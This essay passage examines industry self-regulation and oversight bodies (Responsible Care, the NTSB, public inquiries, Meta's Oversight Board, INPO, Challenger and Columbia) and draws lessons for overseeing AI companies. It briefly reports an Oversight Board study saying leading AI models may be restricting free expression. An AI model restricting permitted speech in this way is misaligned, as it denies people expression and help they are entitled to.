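In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

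The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify acceptable pollution levels. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. In the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry had created Responsible Care for itself after a disaster, and the programme had almost no binding power. There are enough chemical plants to measure what it achieved.

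Because companies chose whether to join, higher pollution among members than non-members could mean that the programme made them careless or that dirty companies were keener to join. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the second explanation was at least partly true. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products.

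King and Lenox then found that members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, even after allowing for their size, visibility and starting level of pollution. But companies differ in ways that no database records, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between companies, such as an old factory or a cautious management. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

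The second method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Membership among the companies studied grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse. They are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than other companies.

They also found that the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before. Non-members accounted for the acceleration. The programme may have worked mainly on companies outside it, by drawing the attention of campaigners and customers to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect on the industry.

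#### A different way to handle the choice to join

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of their 2013 study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for relying on those few switchers and on poor data. King and Lenox had to estimate the size of many plants from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

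Their own solution was to look for something that pushes a company into the programme without affecting pollution at the particular plant under study. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Pollution is recorded for each plant, but a company joins with all its plants, so conditions at one plant can affect whether another becomes a member. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Membership now costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the required improvements anyway, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if pollution in Louisiana changes, the programme is the likely cause.

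Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose 30% of plants without such pressure elsewhere in their company are members, compared with 50% of plants with it, and the groups differ in no other relevant way. If pollution is 3% higher in the second group, the extra 20 percentage points of membership account for that difference. Dividing 3% by 0.20 gives a 15% increase in pollution for each plant that joins.

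The method is also fragile, because dividing by 0.20 makes any direct effect of the pressure on the plant's pollution five times as large. A company that develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana would create such an effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that this does not happen much, and they use statistical tests to look for signs that it does.

In the draft, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. The final analysis, which covers 3,278 plants over the same years, found that plants whose owners joined emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time, so if the instruments are sound, membership set plants back by roughly four years of normal progress.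 The exact figure deserves some caution because it changed so much between versions. But two teams using different methods both found no environmental benefit.

#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion when they later studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that joining the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

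This result needs scrutiny because the benefit of membership appears only after an adjustment for the kind of company that joins. In the raw data, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants (1.59 per 100 a year compared with 1.12), according to the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The adjustment uses the share of a company's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants, which the law requires companies to control strictly. A company that has to cut these anyway gives up less by joining. The paper argues that the rule affects accidents only through membership, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does not stop a worker from falling.

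That argument is reasonable, though a company under heavy pressure from one regulator might tighten its safety in general. The size of the adjustment is more troubling, because under the model member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, almost four times the rate that non-member plants actually had. The estimate is also statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents, which were rare, was not significant.

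Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, matching members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics. This method cannot account for unmeasured differences between the companies, but it does not depend on the argument about air pollutants. It produced an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which is less than a quarter of the main estimate but would still have avoided losses of about $180 million a year. On this evidence, a modest reduction in accidents seems plausible, but a 69% reduction seems much less plausible.

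The same weak programme might prevent accidents without reducing pollution, because accidents cost the company money in damages and insurance, and management can often make them less likely just by paying more attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regular meetings, which probably helped secure that attention. Cutting pollution tends to require expensive new equipment, and where no law limits the chemical, the company may get nothing back. The accident study is the best quantitative evidence that a body without binding power can help just by getting managers to notice a problem.

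For AI, this suggests that an advisory council is more likely to work when the operator itself suffers from the failure. Northgate loses customers when its agent pays invoices twice, so a reminder from its council may be enough. A reminder may be less effective against harms that, like pollution, fall on strangers and are expensive to prevent.

#### Certification, inspections and reputation

From 2005 the association required its members to obtain outside certification. Two studies failed to find the improvement that the results from Gujarat might lead one to expect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the accident records of members and non-members changed after 2005. The difference was not statistically significant. *Third-Party Certification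 and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* applies a similar comparison to emissions from 821 plants and also reports no discernible effect on average.

Serious accidents are so rare that a real improvement could go unnoticed, but that explanation is weaker for emissions, which plants report every year. Another possible explanation is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. The original codes prescribed management practices but didn't set pollution levels, so a certifier could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction plan without finding out whether it produced less waste. In Gujarat, by contrast, technical agencies went back and measured the pollution, and the auditors knew that someone would check their work.

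Membership may also have reduced outside pressure. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although the overall chance of an inspection did not fall. The study focused on planned inspections because a recent accident or complaint does not trigger them. Sending inspectors elsewhere made sense if members had become safer. But the pollution results show that membership could reveal little about a company's conduct, so a regulator that treats it as proof of good conduct reduces its own scrutiny on the basis of a promise.

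The industry's reputation recovered in at least one respect. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm an accident at one chemical company does to the others grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once Responsible Care existed. This is close to what a cynic would predict, since the companies became less vulnerable to each other's accidents without cutting pollution any faster. But a cynic would also have to explain the accident study, and fewer accidents would give outsiders a good reason to stop blaming the whole industry.

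The association's own publications do not settle the matter. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas intensity among its members since 2017. Both figures may be accurate, but members' emissions were also falling in the 1990s, and only a comparison with non-members showed that they were lagging behind.

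That comparison itself seems to have influenced Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, the research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. King is not a neutral source on this, and the certification studies suggest that the later programme still had a long way to go. Even so, it is an example of critics influencing an industry body without sitting on it. They needed plant-by-plant emissions data, which existed because federal law required companies to report it. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

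## What counts of adopted recommendations show

Few oversight bodies have a comparison group like the chemical plants outside Responsible Care. Most defend their record with an implementation rate, the share of their recommendations that the operator is counted as having carried out. The rate measures agreement, which isn't always a result of the body's influence, because an operator will also adopt recommendations to do what it already planned to do.

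### How a rate is made

Operators and oversight bodies both have a reason to be generous when they judge whether a recommendation has been carried out. Operators are judging their own work, and a low adoption rate makes the body look powerless. A body can also raise its rate by asking for less. A council that recommends clearer wording on a help page will have more of its recommendations adopted than one that recommends delaying a product, and members who care about the rate will notice.

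Partial adoption is hard to score. Suppose a council asks for tests before every release, and the company runs them only before major ones. A count of recommendations adopted "in full or in part" gives the company the same credit as full compliance, even though it may have skipped the releases that worried the council.

If a count of adopted recommendations has no deadline, a change made after forty years counts the same as one made after forty days. If the count also leaves out recommendations still under discussion, an operator can avoid recording a refusal by never finishing its assessment.

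### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has for years reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five. The NTSB itself judges whether a recommendation has been adopted. It assesses each reply and assigns a status such as "acceptable action", "unacceptable action" or "acceptable alternate action" (the recipient reached the goal by another route). Anyone can look up each recommendation's status, so outsiders can at least check what went into the total.

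The total includes some recommendations that operators resisted for decades. After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began asking for technology that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Railways resisted the cost for decades. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. By the NTSB's count, about 150 accidents that the technology could have prevented had killed some 300 people in the meantime. An adoption rate with no deadline still counts this recommendation as a success. The recommendation probably helped, because Congress had a worked-out remedy when it wanted one, but the railways installed the technology because the law required it.

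Since 2000, the NTSB has also asked for video recorders in airliner cockpits. Pilots' unions object on privacy grounds, and 25 years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had still not required the recorders.

Regulators may sometimes be right to reject a recommendation. Since 1990 the NTSB has wanted small children on aircraft to have their own seats and restraints instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA declined to require this because it expected some families to drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. If that forecast is correct, adopting this recommendation to reach a perfect implementation rate would have caused more deaths than it prevented.

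### British inquiries and American commissions

A British public inquiry normally disbands once it has reported, so it cannot follow up on its own recommendations. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2018 that nobody in government had overall responsibility for checking whether departments had done what inquiries recommended.

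Acceptance is easy to confuse with implementation. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse sat for seven years and made 20 final recommendations in October 2022. In May 2023, the government said it accepted the need to act on 19 of them, which would be an acceptance rate of 95%. In January 2025, the inquiry's chair, Alexis Jay, complained that the government had implemented none.

A House of Lords committee on statutory inquiries concluded in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024) that governments too often accept recommendations and then fail to carry them out. It proposed a permanent committee of both Houses to monitor what happens after an inquiry reports. In early 2025 the government replied that this was a matter for Parliament, but it promised a public record of recommendations from inquiries since 2024 and of its progress on them. That record would expose a case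 like Jay's sooner, but ministers would still be describing their own progress unless somebody outside government checked the entries.

Research on American commissions is more encouraging. Jordan Tama (2011), in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, studied national security commissions and found that those appointed after a crisis were more likely to bring about reform. A crisis makes politicians want to act, and a commission whose Republican and Democratic members agree gives them a proposal that neither party can easily dismiss. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence within five months of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The commission's former members kept working as a private group, and in late 2005 they graded the government on 41 items, giving it five Fs and twelve Ds.

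Tama's finding doesn't fully separate the effect of the commission from the effect of the crisis. Early in 2001 another commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, proposed a national homeland security agency and attracted little interest. After the September attacks, Congress created a similar department. The advice had hardly changed, so most of the difference in response must have come from the attacks. Without the earlier report, though, Congress might have chosen a different remedy or taken longer to agree on one.

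Amy Zegart (2004), in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes*, objects to judging all presidential commissions by one standard. Presidents appoint some to win public support for a policy, some to gather facts and ideas for officials, and some to get opposing factions to agree. A fact-finding commission could succeed completely without any of its formal recommendations becoming law. A commission created to promote the president's own plan should have a very high implementation rate, because the president already intended to carry it out.

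Governments also choose which crises get a commission. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2010 statistical study of British appointments, *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, found that the decision to appoint an inquiry depended strongly on ministers' short-term interest in avoiding blame, media attention to the event and the government's popularity. Media attention also pushes governments to change policy. Inquiries therefore tend to be appointed where reform was already more likely, and their implementation rates include the effect of that pressure.

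### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board probably has the most detailed public record of any body that a technology company has created to oversee itself. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, the year the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal details from millions of accounts without consent. Critics were also blaming the company for hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Facts*, the company created the Board because it did not want to make important content decisions alone. Meta cannot dismiss Board members, and neither its employees nor their spouses can join.

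The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and Board member, told Lawfare that the Board's work resembles judicial review. Members check Meta's decisions against the company's published content rules, which serve as the statutes, and against international human rights law.

#### Binding rulings and optional advice

When the Board decides that a particular post must stay up or come down, its charter obliges Meta to comply. When it recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. In September 2026, the Board ordered Facebook to remove two deepfake videos, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned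 Meta's decision to leave the councillor's video up because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also made nine recommendations. Meta must remove both videos but can reject all nine recommendations, even though its treatment of similar videos in future depends mostly on them.

Some critics deny that even the rulings are binding. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that they "technically bind no one", because Meta created the Board and no state gave it authority. This is a fair description of the law, but the Board says that in practice Meta has kept its promise to honour the rulings, including those that reversed Meta's own decisions. It is less clear whether a court would enforce Meta's charter.

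Scale is the larger problem. The Board rules on a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives and can take months to decide a case, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Any broad effect on Facebook's users therefore has to come through its recommendations.

#### What the 75% counts

Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, reported in *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations* that it would act on 11 of the 17 areas in which the Board had recommended improvements. In several of the 11, he wrote that February, the company had already acted. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had replied to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025.

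The best-known figure comes from *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, which says Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Mansour, one of the Board's co-chairs, words this more carefully in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, saying that Meta has implemented 75% "in full or in part". *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* makes a still weaker claim, that Meta agreed to "at least some changes" in response to 75% of the recommendations. All three versions could be true of the same data, but the first would probably lead readers to think Meta had complied much more fully.

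Meta and the Board also keep separate records, with different definitions. In its update for the last quarter of 2021, Meta called a recommendation "complete" once it had fully or partially implemented it "in line with our response". So if the Board asks for two changes and Meta promises one, Meta can make that one change and call the recommendation complete. The Board's data team instead asks for proof and sorts the results into seven categories, as the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains.

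| | Meta's record | The Board's record |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Meta | The Board's data team |
| What is the standard? | What Meta said it would do | Progress on the recommendation, with published proof for the top categories |
| What happens to partial implementation? | Meta can mark it complete | It has its own category, but counts towards the 75% |
| What happens to existing practice? | It has its own label, "work Meta already does" | It shares a category with changes that Meta reports but has not proved |

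The Board's method is clearly better, since an operator should not both set the criteria and judge whether it has met them. Its weakness is that the category in the last row combines new safeguards that Meta has built but not documented with safeguards that existed before the Board asked. Only the new safeguards are successes for the Board, so the combined category makes it impossible to tell how much the Board changed.

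An early recommendation on breast cancer shows how much the counts depend on documentation. The Oversight Board asked Meta to stop its automated systems from wrongly flagging posts that raise awareness of symptoms, and Meta said it was implementing this fully. Board staff recorded in one edition of the Board's table that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate this, but in another they listed the same item as demonstrated. Meta eventually showed that over 28 days in 2023, a new classifier sent an additional 1,000 pieces of breast cancer content to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The improvement is useful but tiny for a company that handles billions of posts a day.

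#### One reply, four rates

In March 2026 the Board ruled on a fabricated video of an attack on Israel and made seven recommendations about deceptive AI content. Meta answered on 8 May. According to Mansour, Meta declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content. It said it was already doing what another recommendation asked and had partly implemented three more, on detection tools, watermarks and information about a file's origin. It was still assessing whether the last two were feasible, which called for more consistent use of "High Risk" labels and a clear explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose AI content.

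The same reply produces very different rates:

| What counts as implemented | Result |
|---|---|
| Full implementation of something new | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Full or partial implementation | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Full, partial or already existing | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| The same, leaving out items still under assessment | 4 of 5 (80%) |

These figures are all honest counts, and the reply was at most three months old when Mansour assessed it. But the last row shows why the feasibility label matters. Mansour complains that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. The Board cannot end an assessment, and keeping one open lets Meta avoid the bad publicity of refusing outright.

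One reply to seven recommendations is weak evidence about the 326 that Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but it suggests that the 75% figure does not measure how often Meta does what the Board asks.

#### Better evidence than the rate

The Board's most persuasive evidence comes from specific changes with measured results. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts with a slogan that translates literally as "death to Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters meant "down with Khamenei", and Meta reversed its position. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Comparing the same accounts rules out new users as an explanation, but a surge in the protests could have caused part of the increase. The reversal is harder to attribute to something other than the Board, since Meta had been enforcing the opposite rule.

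The Board's work on cross-check is another strong case. This programme gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, so harmful posts could stay online for days or even months while awaiting review. After a whistleblower revealed the programme's existence, the Board obtained details from Meta and made 32 recommendations. Meta reported that, between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, the time to a decision fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the review queues. Meta might have cleared the backlog after the whistleblower's revelations even without the Board. Still, it had tolerated the delays until outsiders learned of them, and the Board responded to the scandal with specific demands.

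Some results reflect Facebook's size more than the Board's influence. Users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content over 29 days in October 2024, after the Board had recommended such labels in several cases. Other companies were also adopting labels around then, so Meta might well have introduced them without the Board.

Meta also seems to resist recommendations to disclose information about how it moderates posts. After the company wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked it to regularly publish the data it uses to measure the accuracy of its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided the data, nor has it fully explained how certain its algorithms must be before they remove a post. Adding a notice for users is easier than releasing figures that would let outsiders count the company's mistakes, but an implementation rate gives both the same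 weight.

#### A decision outside the count

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and weakened hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on users to report them instead, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*. Meta made these changes without the Oversight Board's input.

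Meta could bypass the Board on one of the largest policy changes since the Board's creation without lowering its implementation rate, because the Board had made no recommendation on the change for Meta to ignore. There is also no obvious way to subtract an earlier improvement from the count when a new policy undermines it.

The Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. For some critics this was not enough. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* describes an open letter in which a coalition of more than 250 members urged the whole Board to leave. In Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025), Ben Wyskida, who speaks for a rival group of critics,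 also called for mass resignation and described the Board as "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized". His group formed because its founders expected the Board to be toothless, so he has not changed his mind.

The members' public criticism is evidence against the simplest co-optation story, in which critics join and fall silent, but it does not show that they influenced the decision. They had come to resemble the accepted dissenters Hirschman described in Lyndon Johnson's administration, except that they could object in public.

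Meta has since asked the Board for advice on a narrower question, and the Board agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes, a system that lets users add context to posts, outside the United States. In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had consulted the Board about how to extend Community Notes abroad, but not about whether to end fact-checking in the United States. An operator that chooses which questions to ask can avoid advice on its most important decisions while still following most of the advice it gets.

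#### Who pays for the criticism

Meta has put more than $200 million into the Board since 2020, The A.V. Club reports, citing TheWrap. The money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back after an unwelcome ruling. Few company councils have similar protection, but it covers only money already committed. The trust had funded the Board up to 2027, and Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would extend this through 2028. Members who want the Board to continue after that will need Meta to pay again, unless they find another source.

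Meta's Oversight Board has been looking for other companies to oversee. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* summarises an Engadget report that the Board had taken steps to formalise work with other companies, but that Meta had so far declined to proceed. The report also described Meta's "dwindling investment" in the Board. Other clients could bring new money and make the Board more credible. They would also weaken Meta's hold over it, which may be one reason for Meta's reluctance, though the company might simply not want to lend its project to competitors.

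#### The offer to oversee AI

Through 2026 the Board increasingly presented itself as a model for AI companies. In July it published a study warning that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. On 1 October the Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI.

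In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would need. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta has bound itself only in part, because it must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but remains free to decide policy. Two of Nossel's colleagues make a similar case in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, urging AI companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific matters and publish their reasons. They also cite Nossel's criticism that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism.

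The members have an interest in this argument, since the Board could gain work from it. But they can point to reversed decisions and published reasons, which most company councils cannot. The Board also admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and that no other social media platform has followed Meta's example. Outside scholars are more critical. The paper summarised in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* calls that term "a tremendous missed opportunity", though its criticism is meant to improve the design of later bodies.

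The defence seems stronger for the rulings than for the 75%. Each ruling concerns a specific post, so anyone can see whether Meta obeyed. An AI oversight body would need an equivalent kind of decision, small enough to review and important enough to matter. A company could easily obey a ruling on one bad chatbot answer, though the model might stay the same, but it would find it much harder to accept a ruling on whether to release the model, which would matter a great deal.

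### A worked example: 75 adopted, five costly

Suppose Northgate's publishing council makes 100 recommendations over three years, Northgate adopts 75, and the council announces an implementation rate of 75%. An auditor then compares each recommendation with Northgate's internal plans from the week before the council issued it.

Northgate had already planned 60 of the 75 changes. Another 10 were new but cost it nothing, such as a clearer warning on a settings page. The remaining five were new and expensive, and one delayed a release by six weeks. Only these five, which make up 5% of the council's recommendations, show that the council constrained Northgate.

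However, five underestimates what the council achieved. Northgate would not have made the 10 free changes without it, so the council caused at least 15 changes. Northgate might also have dropped some of the 60 planned changes in its next budget round. If it normally carries out 70% of its plans, but carried out all 60 of these because the council had recommended them in public, the council deserves credit for another 18, or 33 in total. A 75% adoption rate can therefore include five costly concessions and 33 changes that the council caused.

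Small changes can add up, too. If each of the 10 free changes prevents 2% of the wrong payments that remain, together they prevent about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). A cheap change can also matter because it reaches many people. Meta followed a recommendation to let first-time offenders complete a short educational exercise instead of receiving a penalty, and nearly three million people started the exercise within three months in early 2025.

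But a count of adopted changes leaves out the 25 that Northgate refused. If one of those was the overnight test, and skipping it leads to another night of double payments, customers could lose more than all the small improvements saved them. The improvements also have to last. A company that accepts a dozen minor safeguards and then drops a major one without consulting anyone may end up less safe, even if its implementation rate is excellent.

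A council could find out fairly easily how many of its adopted recommendations the operator had already planned to carry out. Before the council publishes each set of recommendations, the operator would give an outside auditor a dated list of the changes it plans to make, and the auditor would later publish the overlap. The operator might pad the list to deny the council credit, but it would then have to explain why it never made some of the listed changes. The council would also have to agree to the check, knowing that its headline figure would probably fall.

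## Safety regulation after disasters in other industries

AI oversight bodies are too new for anyone to know whether the changes they win will last. Nuclear power, spaceflight, offshore drilling and aviation have much longer records, and some include a second accident that tested the reforms made after the first.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College, and gave it six months to report.

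The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island could not compel evidence until late May, when Congress let it issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony, according to its *Commission Operations and Methodology*. Its staff of over 60 then took more than 150 depositions. They learned that Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, had warned colleagues 13 months before the accident that operators might shut off cooling water too early, as operators had in a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The manufacturer never passed this warning on to Three Mile Island.

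The commissioners disagreed about whether to halt new construction permits until the president and Congress had considered the findings. Six voted for the halt, four voted against and two abstained, which left the proposal one vote short. Kemeny (1979), in *Supplemental Views*, regretted the result. Pigford, in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, objected to any such sanction because the members had not studied the alternatives to nuclear energy. The commission published both statements.

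The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had neglected overall safety. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter endorsed "the letter and the spirit" of the recommendations but kept the five commissioners and asked Congress for a stronger chairman. Most of the NRC opposed even this more limited plan. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, the NRC's chairman had to present the majority's view that the plan would make regulation worse, but he told Congress that he disagreed with parts of that view.

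#### The industry's own inspector

The commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. The commission that later investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill admired INPO and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual*.

INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third of them are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. They spend two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot,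 and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

The executives care because a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all, and because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by the time of the Deepwater report none had tried.

The NRC, which can close a plant, backs up the insurer. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. They sent letters and scheduled extra visits, but the owner's response did not satisfy them. The plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to, more than two years after the first reports. INPO then attacked the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*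 (2025) cites researchers who argue that such self-regulation depends on a constant threat of stricter government regulation, and Peach Bottom fits that argument well.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judges INPO a surprising success. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the following decades, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. But every nuclear utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Stricter NRC rules may explain part of the improvement, and so may the utilities' financial self-interest. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

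The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has also had bad failures. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum (2008) points out that INPO's standards are supposed to be higher than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so when a plant falls below the NRC's standards, INPO must already have missed the problem. Outsiders could not have raised the alarm, because INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities and, in limited ways, to the insurer and the NRC.

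Both parts of the system are now under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chairman has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a presidential order telling the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the preoccupation that Kemeny's commission criticised. A letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 47 regulations under revision and asks whether anyone has assessed their combined effect. These changes do not prove that plants have become less safe. But INPO built its record when everyone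 in the industry belonged and a regulator stood ready to act, and both conditions now look less secure.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

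President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and ordered government agencies to give it the information it needed. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, preferred to question engineers himself. At a televised hearing he put a piece of O-ring material in iced water to show that it lost its spring when cold. He also found that engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

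In his memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, Feynman recounts threatening to take his name off the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident unless it included his own assessment unaltered. The assessment became an appendix and is now better known than the report. Losing a Nobel laureate's name would have damaged the commission far more than an unwelcome appendix did. Few members of any oversight body have such leverage.

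Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, had less protection. After he told the commission about the engineers' objections, his company demoted him. Rogers publicly rebuked Thiokol, members of Congress threatened its contracts, and McDonald later led the redesign of the booster joint.

The new joint worked, but the new safety office did not work as the Rogers Commission had intended. The commission had asked for an office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a safety office at headquarters within weeks, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later found that its head lacked that authority and that safety staff elsewhere still depended on those programmes for funding. Government auditors had pointed out the funding problem in 1990. Another review concluded in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough,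 and a task force in 2002 proposed giving independent safety staff a "third key", without which no shuttle could launch.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers had refused. NASA appointed the investigating board itself, then revised the board's charter after members of Congress questioned its independence.

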